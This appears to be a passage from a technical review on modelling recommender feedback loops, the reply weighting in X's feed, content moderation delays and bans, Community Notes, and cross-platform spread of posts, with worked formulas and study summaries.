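### Users who refuse, and recommenders that plan ahead

Users in these models can't protect themselves from what they are shown. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, let them refuse. If a user clicks on a recommended post with stance u, the opinion changes in much the same way as before, with the addition of friends' influence:

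x(t+1) = α × x(0) + β × [friends' average opinion] + (1 − α − β) × u

If the user does not click, the last term disappears and the other two are scaled up to fill its place:

x(t+1) = [α × x(0) + β × (friends' average opinion)] / (α + β)

A reactive user's chance of clicking falls by a constant factor every time their opinion is too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommended posts and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original opinion, this chance falls to zero in the long run, so the recommender no longer has any direct influence on the user.

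The recommender still influences users who never click, through their friends. Suppose that α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, everyone starts at 0, and the platform keeps recommending posts with a stance of 1. People who always click settle at 0.43. One person who never clicks, but whose friends all do, still drifts to 0.18. Refusing to click also means missing posts the user might have enjoyed, so it is worthwhile only for people who care enough about keeping their original opinion.

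The proof assumes that other users don't react and that the platform repeats the same recommendation forever. Real recommenders respond to refusal. When TikTok accounts skipped cooking videos, for example, the topic's share of their feeds fell by about half. A platform that detected a refusal might switch to posts the user was happy with, or to a milder version of the same message that the user would accept. The model also makes the strong assumption that people accurately remember what they used to think.

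Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, consider a recommender that plans ahead. It knows everyone's opinions and chooses recommendations to minimise a total cost over unlimited time. Engagement lowers the cost, while extreme opinions, strong recommendations and several other things raise it. In a stripped-down version with one user and one topic, the cost at each moment is:

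−E × x × u + P × x² + C × u²

Here x is the user's opinion, u is the stance of the recommendation, and E, P and C are the weights on engagement, extreme opinions and strong recommendations. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is u = E × x / (2C), which brings the cost to:

(P − E² / 4C) × x²

If E² is greater than 4PC, the bracket is negative and the platform does better the more extreme the user is. With P and C both at 1, this happens once E exceeds 2. A platform that doubles the weight on engagement therefore has to quadruple the penalty on extreme opinions to keep the bracket from turning negative.

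Mariano and Frasca derive a similar condition for many users and topics. If the weights satisfy it, standard control theory applies and the system is well behaved. If they don't, the best policy may let opinions grow without ever settling, or there may be no best policy, only a series of ever better ones. Opinions in the model have no upper limit, so this growth is best read as a warning that something is wrong with the goal, not as a forecast of how extreme people would become. Real platforms don't know their users' opinions and may put no penalty on extreme ones.

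The engagement term, E × x × u, is largest when the user and the recommendation are on the same side. Clicks in Rossi and colleagues' model and likes in Davidson and Ye's model also depend on agreement.

### When people engage with what they oppose

Data from X suggest that this is true of some reactions but not others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds. Participants also stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the security of society, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed.

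Epstein and colleagues then examined which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to put in the "For You" feed, so their results concern ranking rather than recommendation. They measured alignment by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Participants' own values compared with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
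|---|---|---|
| Posts that the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. But the algorithm tended to pick posts that conflicted with those values (average correlation −0.15). It was choosing from posts that suited them fairly well overall, so most of what people saw may still not have offended them. A second study by the same team found a similar result for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.04).

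Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Only 6.8% of the participants' reactions were replies, but X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If X's predictions matched how often people reacted, replies would have supplied between half and two thirds of the combined score from likes, reposts and replies. A user who argues with a post would then get more posts of the same kind, and argue with those too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the earlier audit by Milli and colleagues, fits this account. Its participants were less likely to prefer the political tweets the engagement ranking had selected, even though Twitter's internal tests showed this ranking kept people on the site longer.

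The evidence for the reply mechanism is thin. The data on personal reactions cover 961 events from 149 people, and an estimated 65 of those events were replies. The posts that Democrats replied to were also much less at odds with their values than the posts the algorithm amplified, so their replies can hardly explain the whole effect. Another explanation is that X favoured the same posts for everybody. The algorithm amplified posts that expressed tradition, conformity and security, and demoted posts that expressed caring. People who put caring first would find such a feed misaligned with their values even if they had never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

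The best support for it comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Bier responded in a post that predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry, and that X had known this. He said this was no longer true because in July 2026 X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) covers the July change, which X announced as a small tweak to make posts more visible to mutual followers.

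Bier gave no data for the size of the reduction. In X's August code, friends' posts get four times the usual reply weight, not fifteen times. The change leaves the reply weight for strangers' posts unchanged, so it reduces ragebait only when friends have posted enough to displace it. A model of X in 2024 should probably include a strong feedback loop through angry replies. The strength of this loop in late 2026 is unknown.

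Allowing for disagreement can reverse what a closed-loop model predicts. In Rossi and colleagues' model it takes one change of sign:

chance of a reaction = ½ − ½ × o(t) × p(t)

A user who starts at 0.30 now reacts more to "against" articles, so the site shows more of them, and they pull the user's opinion past the middle. Once the opinion is negative, the user reacts more to "for" articles, and the feed eventually shifts back toward them. The feedback loop now keeps returning opinions to the centre instead of driving them outward.

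That result depends on opposing articles being persuasive. If they instead hardened the user's opinion as much as agreeable articles do, the opinion would settle at 0.65. This is close to the original model's 0.60, but the feed would contain nearly the opposite mix of articles. To tell the two versions apart, a modeller would need data on what people saw as well as on their opinions.

Simulated users should therefore have at least two reactions, one that depends on agreement and one that can come from disagreement. Suppose a user likes 20% of agreeable posts and 5% of opposing ones, but replies to 1% of the agreeable posts and 3% of the opposing ones. With X's 2023 weights, the opposing posts score 0.43 and the agreeable ones 0.235. With a like weight of 0.708 and a reply weight of 5, probably the values in December 2026, the agreeable posts score slightly higher, at 0.192 compared with 0.185.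 Changing the weights would therefore move this user from a feed that favours opposing posts to one that slightly favours agreeable ones.

### How people who post adapt

People who post can see which posts do well and may write more like them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about feeds have focused on whether they change readers' beliefs and have missed this effect on what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn which kinds spread, and what is available to read gradually changes. De Pasquale and colleagues likewise describe creators moving toward the formats and topics that earn engagement. They add that early engagement leads to more promotion, which makes it harder for newcomers to get noticed.

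A simple way to model this is to let the mix of posts respond to views. Let V₁ be the average views of a provocative post, V₀ the average views of a calm one, and s the strength of people's response. The odds are the number of provocative posts divided by the number of calm ones:

odds next month = odds this month × (V₁ / V₀)ˢ

Suppose that provocative posts get 20% more views than other posts and at first make up 10% of all posts. If s is 1, they make up 41% after ten months and 81% after twenty. If s is 0.1, they make up only 14% after twenty months. A small, steady advantage can thus greatly change the mix of posts or hardly affect it, depending on s, which audits of feeds do not measure. The advantage might also shrink as provocative posts become common and compete with one another.

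Audits could miss the change. In this example, a comparison of the algorithmic feed with a chronological one would find the same advantage for provocative posts in every month, because both feeds draw on the same pool of increasingly provocative posts. Experiments that switch some users to a chronological feed can miss it too, because those users still read posts that other people wrote with the ranked feed in mind. Clementson uses this argument to reconcile mixed findings on short-term persuasion with a serious risk to the supply of information.

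Clementson's article is a commentary and does not test the argument, and the evidence from X is indirect. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts gained reach in the algorithmic feed if they posted agitating material, which gives people a reason to post it. By January 2026, users were sharing tips for gaining reach based on the published code, such as answering every comment and keeping links out of posts. X's new label for posts that push people to reply also suggests that such posts had become common enough to be a problem. But none of this shows how much the average person changes what they write. Posts overall could also become more provocative without anyone changing, if people whose calm posts get few views leave.

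A good test would follow the same accounts through a change in the ranking rule. The July 2026 change is suitable because it gave people whose followers mostly follow them back a new reason to write for friends, but gave much less reason to accounts with large one-way audiences. If the two groups' posts had followed similar trends before the change, and the first group's posts became calmer than the second's over the following months, that would be evidence of adaptation, and the size of the difference would help to estimate s. Without such an estimate, a modeller can run the simulation with s at zero and again at a high value, and report how far the conclusions differ.

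## Modelling moderation and estimating how much spread it prevents

Ranking may favour a post that the platform's own rules forbid. The platform can then remove, demote or label the post, or suspend its author. A simple formula gives the effect on exposure:

share of exposure prevented = share of offending posts caught × share of their views still to come × cut in those views

If a platform catches 40% of offending posts when a quarter of their views are still to come, removing them prevents 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of the exposure. Demoting them so that they lose 75% of those remaining views prevents 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The formula assumes that the caught posts are as popular as the missed ones and that nobody changes their behaviour afterwards, and both assumptions often fail.

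### What each action changes

Removal ends all further exposures to a post, including those through reshares. Demotion reduces the number of viewers per share. A label leaves the post in the feed and mainly lowers the chance that a viewer reshares it. All three therefore lower the reproduction number, R. Suspension prevents the author's later posts.

In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) use earlier field studies to assign average figures to these actions. Their model uses private warnings instead of public labels.

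| Action | Cut in the post's visibility | Effect on the author's later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 10% less harmful |
| Demotion | 75% | None |
| Removal | 100% | 20% less harmful, 20% fewer |
| Ban | 100% | No more posts |

People may also hold back before they post because they expect moderation. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) represents moderation as a penalty on users who express, or consider expressing, an attitude outside a permitted range. The feed can then look more moderate than its users are, so an opinion model that includes this effect should store what people think separately from what they post.

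### How delay reduces the effect

Suppose a post's hourly views halve every six hours. Half of all its views come in the first six hours, so removal at that point prevents the other half. After 24 hours the rate has halved four times, and removal prevents only one sixteenth. For a half-life of h hours and a delay of d hours:

share of views still to come = 2^(−d/h)

Most tweets fade faster than this. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023, *The Half-Life of a Tweet*) tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets in January 2023. The median tweet got half of its first day's views within 79.5 minutes (the mean was 131.6 minutes). Facebook posts last longer. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*) found that posts by US news publishers and influencers got 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours, which corresponds to a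 half-life of about nine hours.

| Half-life | Prevented by removal after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (median tweet) | 59% | 4% | Almost nothing |
| 6 hours (example) | 89% | 50% | 6% |
| 9 hours (Facebook news posts) | 93% | 63% | 16% |

The formula gives a result close to Goldstein and colleagues' estimate. Removed posts in their normal period had been up for a median of 21 hours, so with a nine-hour half-life, the formula implies that removal prevented 20% of engagement. Their estimate, based on predicting how much engagement each post would have received if left up, was 21.2%. The match is partly luck, since removal times varied a lot and publishers may have deleted some of the posts themselves.

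The median tweet is a poor guide to the posts moderators care about, because hardly anyone sees it. Half of the tweets studied by Pfeffer and colleagues had seven views or fewer after half an hour. The misleading posts in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) averaged almost three million views. The paper's figures imply that about 41% of those views came after X had attached a fact-checking note, even though half of the notes took more than 23 hours to appear. A modeller should therefore measure the half-life on the kind of post being moderated.

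An average delay can also mislead. Suppose a platform has the same chance of removing a post in every hour that it stays up, with a mean delay of τ hours. The share of views prevented is then:

1 / (1 + 0.693 × τ/h)

With a mean delay of 24 hours and a half-life of six hours, this gives 27%, over four times as much as when every post waits exactly 24 hours. Most of the benefit comes from the posts that the platform happens to catch early.

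In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of random removal with about 10,000 users. They took the delays from an EU database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. For content that platforms had removed as illegal in 2024, the fitted mean delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. In the simulation, mean delays below nine hours cut exposure to illegal content by about 95% or more. A mean delay of one day cut it by about 60%, and delays of more than 46 days did not noticeably reduce the amount in circulation.

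The figure for YouTube may mislead because about 92% of its records concern copyright, and the mean delay for hate speech was only 12 days. The 60% reduction from removal within a day looks high for an ordinary tweet. By the formula above, it implies a half-life of about 25 hours, so posts in the simulation seem to circulate much longer than most real ones.

### How much hate speech platforms catch

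Delay matters only for posts that the platform acts on. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such action is, using 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on 21 September 2022 and labelled by trained native speakers. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. Account suspensions, which are certainly the platform's doing, removed 8.6% of all the hateful tweets.

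Even these figures overstate the enforcement of the hate speech rules, because people delete their own tweets and platforms suspend accounts for other reasons. Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than similar tweets that were not hateful (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. A modeller who set the catch rate for hate speech at 20% would give the policy about eight times its estimated effect.

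Tonneau and colleagues found that violent hate speech on Twitter was no more likely to disappear than other hate speech, and that popular hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear than obscure ones. A simulation in which moderators catch the most visible posts first would therefore have overestimated how much spread moderation prevented on Twitter in 2022. The study covers one day's text posts, and Elon Musk bought the company a month into the five-month window, so its rates describe Twitter at that time rather than X today.

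A model also needs a rate at which the platform wrongly removes harmless posts. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. A platform using the best automatic classifiers would have to remove the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets to catch half of the hateful ones, and would delete about 21 other tweets for each hateful one. Many of those would be rude without attacking a protected group, and some would be quoting hate speech to criticise it.

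Human reviewers can sort these cases. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who start with tweets that score high on both predicted hate and early engagement. With as many moderators as X had reported, review soon after posting prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. These estimates use engagement in place of views and depend on reviewers reaching the tweets quickly.

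### Community Notes

X's Community Notes are the best-studied labels. Volunteers write a note on a post they think is misleading, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023. For each of the 6,757 posts that got a public note, they built a comparison from posts that had no public note but whose views, likes and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared.

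| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The difference between the columns is the reduction lost because notes appear late. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut lifetime reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. This delay may explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no reduction in engagement after X expanded the programme.

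How a simulation models a note also matters. In a test that Slaughter and colleagues cite, X found that notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a post. If R is 0.5 without a note, one share leads to 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 further share on average. A note that makes users 30% less likely to share lowers R to 0.35, and further shares to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. This 46% fall matches the measured one, so the two results are consistent if R is about 0.5.

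The same model predicts views less accurately. If every view came from the original post or a reshare of it, and all shares had equal audiences, views would fall by at least 23%, well above the measured 13.5%. Many views probably come from X's recommendations, which a drop in reposts affects less. A simulation that spreads posts only through reshares will therefore tend to overestimate how much a label reduces exposure.

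Most misleading posts never get a public note. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, 16.9% of posts with a proposed note got a public one. If all those posts were misleading and equally popular, the notes would have prevented 0.169 × 5.5% = 0.9% of their views. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes from the period up to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful rating and disappeared. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that volunteers propose notes on hard-to-check claims as often as on easy ones, but that raters tend to skip those on hard-to-check claims. A simulation that gives every false post the same chance of a label would therefore miss this bias toward claims that are easy to refute.

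AI has changed the system considerably since those data were collected. X opened note-writing to AI programs in September 2025, and the number of notes displayed publicly each day has risen by 86%. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the displayed notes in June 2026. People still decide which notes appear by rating them, and their time is now the limiting factor. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) finds that submissions grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while ratings per note fell by 35%, so total ratings rose by only about 3%.

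Notes do not seem to reform the people who receive them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared users whose posts got a public note with users whose posts had notes proposed but never shown, for four weeks before and after. On average, neither the number of posts nor the number of misleading ones changed detectably, but the quarter of users who had been most misleading beforehand posted 10.2% more. In a model, a note should therefore affect the post and leave the user's later behaviour unchanged. A variation to test is a small increase in posting by the most misleading users.

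### Emergency measures in 2020 and 2021

Around the US election of November 2020, Facebook made temporary changes to its feed, including giving more weight to news publishers that it rated as trustworthy. A simulation can represent this as a boost in the ranking score that lasts a few weeks. The effect is hard to estimate from before-and-after data, because the news was changing at the same time. (The measures also overlapped with Meta's experiments on feeds and political attitudes.)

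After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook widened its rules against content supporting the attack and the "Stop the Steal" campaign. Goldstein and colleagues found that it began removing older posts on 12 January. They counted 1,416 such removals, which prevented less than 1% of the posts' predicted future engagement, so the number of removals alone would have suggested a much larger effect.

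After the January 6th insurrection, Twitter suspended 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated after the suspensions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, the suspended accounts stopped posting, their followers had less to reshare, and other users who regularly spread false claims left by choice. The number of people in the panel sharing QAnon conspiracy content fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

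The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The suspensions came at the end of a long dispute over the election, when interest in many of the false claims might have faded anyway. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the odds of content coming from a community of right-wing US leaders were 0.14 times what earlier data predicted, and 0.36 times in a later period, so the effect had partly worn off. Academics also disagree about bans, partly because suspended users may move to other platforms, as *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* points out.

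### Bans in a simulation of Italian vaccine posts

A simple way to estimate the effect of a ban is to delete the account from past data and measure the misinformation that remains, but this assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way without the account. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) measures the resulting error with a simulation based on Italian Twitter posts about COVID-19 vaccines. The data cover 306 days from December 2020 and contain 819,952 posts and reshares by 74,234 users. A post counts as low-quality if it links to a site with a poor reliability rating.

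The team used an automated search to fit how active users are and how their activity varies over time. They then tried 5,040 combinations of settings for post quality and kept the one that best matched the data. In that combination, 18% of users draw their posts from a mostly low-quality range. The fitted simulation came close to the real data on several measures. Original posts made up 57.7% of activity, against 54.7% in the real data, and the Gini coefficient for activity was 0.79, against 0.83.

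On day 186, the simulation banned the top five accounts as ranked by one of four methods for finding spreaders of misinformation. In the real data, the five most influential accounts accounted for about 65% of low-quality reshares a day after that date and about 40% after 120 days. The team ran the ban on 30 artificial networks of 50,000 users each. On each network, they also ran the simulation without a ban and deleted the same accounts' later activity from that run's record.

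| Method for choosing the five accounts | Fall in low-quality share, deleted from the record | Fall when banned during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Index of recent influence | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Machine-learning classifier | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Number of low-quality reposts | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Coordination with other accounts | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

When the remaining users could react, one of the two effective methods lost 21% of its predicted benefit and the other lost 12%. The evidence for the 12% loss is borderline (p = 0.05). The other two methods had little predicted benefit to begin with.

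The loss occurs because the remaining users reshare other low-quality posts instead. Suppose people make 1,000 reshares a day, 100 of them low-quality, and the banned accounts make 40 of those 100. Deleting the 40 from the record leaves 60 low-quality reshares out of 960, or 6.25%. If users instead replace them with 40 other reshares, ten of them low-quality, the share is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. The ban then lowers the low-quality share from 10% by 3 percentage points, a fifth less than the 3.75 points estimated by deleting reshares.

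Much of this compensation follows from how the model works. Each simulated user's level of activity comes from the fitted distribution and does not fall when a favourite source disappears, so the user has to share something else. Real users might share less, or leave, as some did in January 2021. In that case, deleting accounts from the record could understate the effect of a ban. Verdolotti and colleagues checked the simulation against the real data for deleted accounts, but they had no real ban to show how the remaining users would react. The 21% is therefore best used as one plausible value, along with zero and some negative values.

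The simulation also has no outside news events, new accounts or changes to the algorithm. Its median delay between a post and the first reshare is 4.9 hours, compared with about six minutes in the data, so it is unsuitable for studying removal within hours. The results might also differ for larger bans. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* notes that a large account that regularly shares false stories in their first five minutes contributes far more to their spread than a small one that joins in hours later. Its model therefore draws the audience sizes at each time step from real data.

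### Sanctions that adapt

In the models described so far, the moderation rules stay fixed during a run. In Tessa and colleagues' model, published in September 2026, the moderator adjusts as the platform changes. The model simulates 10,000 users over 100 time steps. At each step the moderator checks how far the harmfulness of posts, the number of posts and the engagement they get are from target values. For each post, it then chooses no action, a warning, a demotion, a removal or a ban. The more successful of two adaptive versions reacts to how far the platform is from its targets, how long it has been off target and whether the gap is growing.

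Tessa and colleagues score each strategy by adding up the squared distances from the three targets, so lower is better. Under normal conditions, doing nothing scored 0.46 and removing every post above a fixed level of harm scored 0.65. Matching the severity of the sanction to each post scored 0.32, and the better adaptive moderator scored 0.06. When an outside event temporarily made users more harmful, all the scores got worse, but the adaptive moderator still did best, at 0.65 compared with 1.24 for matched sanctions.

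Fixed removal brought harm down to the target but scored worse than no moderation because it also reduced activity and engagement, which count as much as harm in the score. These losses are large because the model assumes that each removal permanently lowers the author's activity. It also assumes that a warning permanently makes an author less harmful, which favours moderators that can use mild sanctions. The study of authors who received Community Notes found no such improvement, although a public note differs from a private warning. Engagement in the model depends only on the author and the harmfulness of the post, so nothing spreads from user to user. The results are therefore little evidence of how far adaptive sanctions would reduce the spread of a post.

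### Choosing realistic settings

Platforms rely more on labels written by users than they did in 2021. Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and now runs its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. YouTube and TikTok are testing similar systems. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, which its chatbot Grok drafts and volunteers refine, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. Platforms still remove illegal content, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to do so "expeditiously". As Truong and colleagues explain, this requirement replaced stricter national deadlines, such as Germany's 24 hours for obviously illegal posts. A model of a US feed in 2026 should therefore have more user-written labels and fewer professional fact-checks than one of 2021, and a model of a European feed should have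 separate settings for illegal content.

Leaving moderation out usually makes a model overstate the spread of offending posts, while assuming perfect moderation makes it understate their spread, sometimes by a larger margin. Suppose offending posts would get a million views without moderation, and the platform removes 40% of them after they have received three quarters of their views. The true total is then 900,000 views. A model without moderation gives a million, which is 11% too high. A model that removes the same 40% instantly gives 600,000, which is a third too low, and one that removes every offending post instantly gives zero.

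As with ranking, a reshare chance fitted to real share counts already includes the effect of past moderation, so adding moderation afterwards would count that effect twice. It is safer to fit the reshare chance with moderation running at its historical strength before making the moderation stricter or looser.

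## Modelling spread between platforms

A post that one platform removes may still circulate on another, and a suspended user can open an account elsewhere. A model of a single platform treats both as gone. Material travels between platforms in three ways, and modelling each requires its own data.

| Flow | Data that identify it | What one platform's data show |
|---|---|---|
| Links and copied posts | Web addresses, matching text or video | A new post with no visible source |
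| People who use several platforms | Surveys, browsing panels, matching usernames | A user who takes up a topic for no visible reason |
| People who move after a ban | Matching usernames, activity on both platforms before and after | A user who falls silent, or a newcomer with no past |

Links between platforms are the easiest form of spread to trace. *The Interconnected Nature of Online Harm and Moderation* uses 600 million tweets about the 2020 US election to study who shared videos that YouTube had moderated. Copies are harder to trace. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) reports that after YouTube deleted the anti-vaccine film *Plandemic* in May 2020, tweets linking to the original soon stopped, but people kept tweeting links to re-uploaded copies for the rest of the month. It also cites a survey in which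 the median American used three social media platforms, so using several platforms is common.

### Two platforms that keep a post alive

Suppose that each share on platform A or B causes 0.8 further shares on its own platform and 0.3 on the other.

| | Caused by one share on A | Caused by one share on B |
|---|---|---|
| New shares on A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| New shares on B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On its own, each platform would have a reproduction number, R, of 0.8, and the spread would die out. If each starts with 100 shares, then in the next round A gets 80 from its own users and 30 from B, for a total of 110, and B also gets 110. The combined total grows by 10% every round, so the pair has an R of 1.1.

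If A halves its internal spread to 0.4, the next round brings 40 + 30 = 70 shares on A and 30 + 80 = 110 on B. The round after that brings 61 and 109. The total falls by 10%, then by 6%, and the decline settles at about 4% a round, so the combined R is 0.96. Mathematicians call this long-run growth factor the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the grid of four numbers. If a and d are the internal numbers and b and c the two cross-platform ones, then:

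R = ½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

A has to cut its internal spread below 0.55 to bring the combined R under 1. Deleting every copy on A once would not be enough, because if B still had 100 shares, 30 new ones would appear on A in the next round. *Preventing the Spread of Online Harms* (2022) reports the same pattern in a larger model, where material can seem to be gone from one platform, survive on others and then return.

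After the change, a post that starts on A would still get 16.7 shares on average, 6.7 on A and 10 on B. Somebody with data only from A would expect far fewer. Before the change they would see shares growing by 10% a round and estimate A's own R at 1.1, so they would expect halving it to give 0.55 and a mean cascade of 2.2 shares.

### Estimating the flows

Researchers have usually estimated such a matrix with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event either arises on its own or is caused by an earlier one. *The Web Centipede* (2017) fitted one to the times at which links to news sites appeared on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each fitted weight is the average number of posts on one platform that a post on another directly causes. A background rate accounts for the influence of the rest of the web. Later work in the same line, *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through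 the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019), found that Twitter caused by far the most links on the other platforms. These weights describe the platforms of the 2010s and cover only posts that contain a link.

Newer studies trace claims instead. For *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025), Gerard, Blas and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts about the 2024 US election from X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram. They used a language model to extract the claims in each post, then clustered the claims into 10,679 narratives. Of these, 27.6% appeared on one platform at least 48 hours before they reached ten posts on another. In about 70% of those cases, activity on the earlier platform helped predict activity on the later one, even after accounting for the later platform's own past activity.

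Gerard and colleagues then tried to predict which narratives would cross between platforms within seven days. In the scores below, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Basis of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Users who share the same web addresses | 0.50 |
| Users who share the same hashtags | 0.50 |
| Hawkes process | 0.56 |
| How often narratives had crossed between each pair of platforms before | 0.79 |
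| Users who discuss the same narratives, plus past crossings | 0.94 |

The Hawkes process might have done better with more careful fitting. But the failure of web addresses suggests that calibrating a model on links alone is risky. The simple record of past crossings did surprisingly well, and it is practical for modellers because it needs only one number for each pair of platforms.

Even a good prediction does not show that one platform influenced another. The system, run afterwards on the stored posts, detected a rumour on Telegram on 2 September 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and forecast that it would reach X within three days. The rumour began circulating on X on 5 September and passed 9,000 posts on the 7th. However, it had started in local Facebook groups, which the data do not cover, so X users may not have got it from Telegram.

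Overlap is even weaker evidence of movement between platforms. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) found that 99.2% of 2,513 election narratives appeared on at least two of the three platforms it covered, but the platforms' users may have been reacting to the same news. Real movement could also exceed the 27.6% figure, which excludes anything that crossed in less than two days. Researchers can measure only the flows for which they can get data. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) pairs Telegram with Reddit partly because X has restricted access to its posts.

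### When YouTube changed its recommendations

Changes to a platform give better evidence of influence. On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would stop recommending potentially harmful videos but leave them online. Buntain and colleagues compared the YouTube links that people posted on Twitter and Reddit in the four months before and after. The table gives each group's percentage of all YouTube links.

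| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as conspiracy content | 0.182 → 0.144 | 0.148 → 0.087 |
| From a network of politically extreme channels | 0.134 → 0.127 | 0.341 → 0.276 |
| From conspiracy-oriented channels | 0.206 → 0.266 | 0.191 → 0.201 |
| From mainstream news channels | 0.210 → 0.307 | 0.441 → 0.526 |

In their statistical model, sharing of the conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day on both platforms, and sharing of the extreme channels' videos by about 0.3% a day. But sharing of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels rose by about 16% on Reddit. Perhaps these channels switched to milder videos that YouTube still recommended.

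The fall for conspiracy videos may be partly an artefact, because the list of them came from videos that YouTube had recommended heavily. Once YouTube cut those recommendations, fewer new videos could get onto the list. The extreme channels are a better guide to the scale of the effect. Their videos fell from 7.8% of a sample of YouTube's recommendations in early February to 0.4% later that month, a cut of 95%, but their percentage of links fell by only 5% on Twitter and 19% on Reddit. Most of the sharing apparently came from people who could find the videos without a recommendation.

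In the two-platform example, the change on A left the outflow from A to B at 0.3. If demotion on A also halved that outflow, the combined R would be 0.89 instead of 0.96. The YouTube figures suggest a value nearer to 0.96.

The flow of links between platforms can also depend on a single feature. On 1 February 2019, YouTube removed a feature that automatically tweeted a creator's new videos, and the percentage of tweets with a YouTube link dropped sharply. A model fitted to data spanning that date would have wrongly represented the drop as a loss of interest.

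### When banned communities move

Banning a community can send its members to another platform, but many stay on the original one or quit without joining another. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites an estimate that 15% of the users affected by a large wave of Reddit bans in 2020 left the site for good. The estimate does not measure how many of them moved to another platform.

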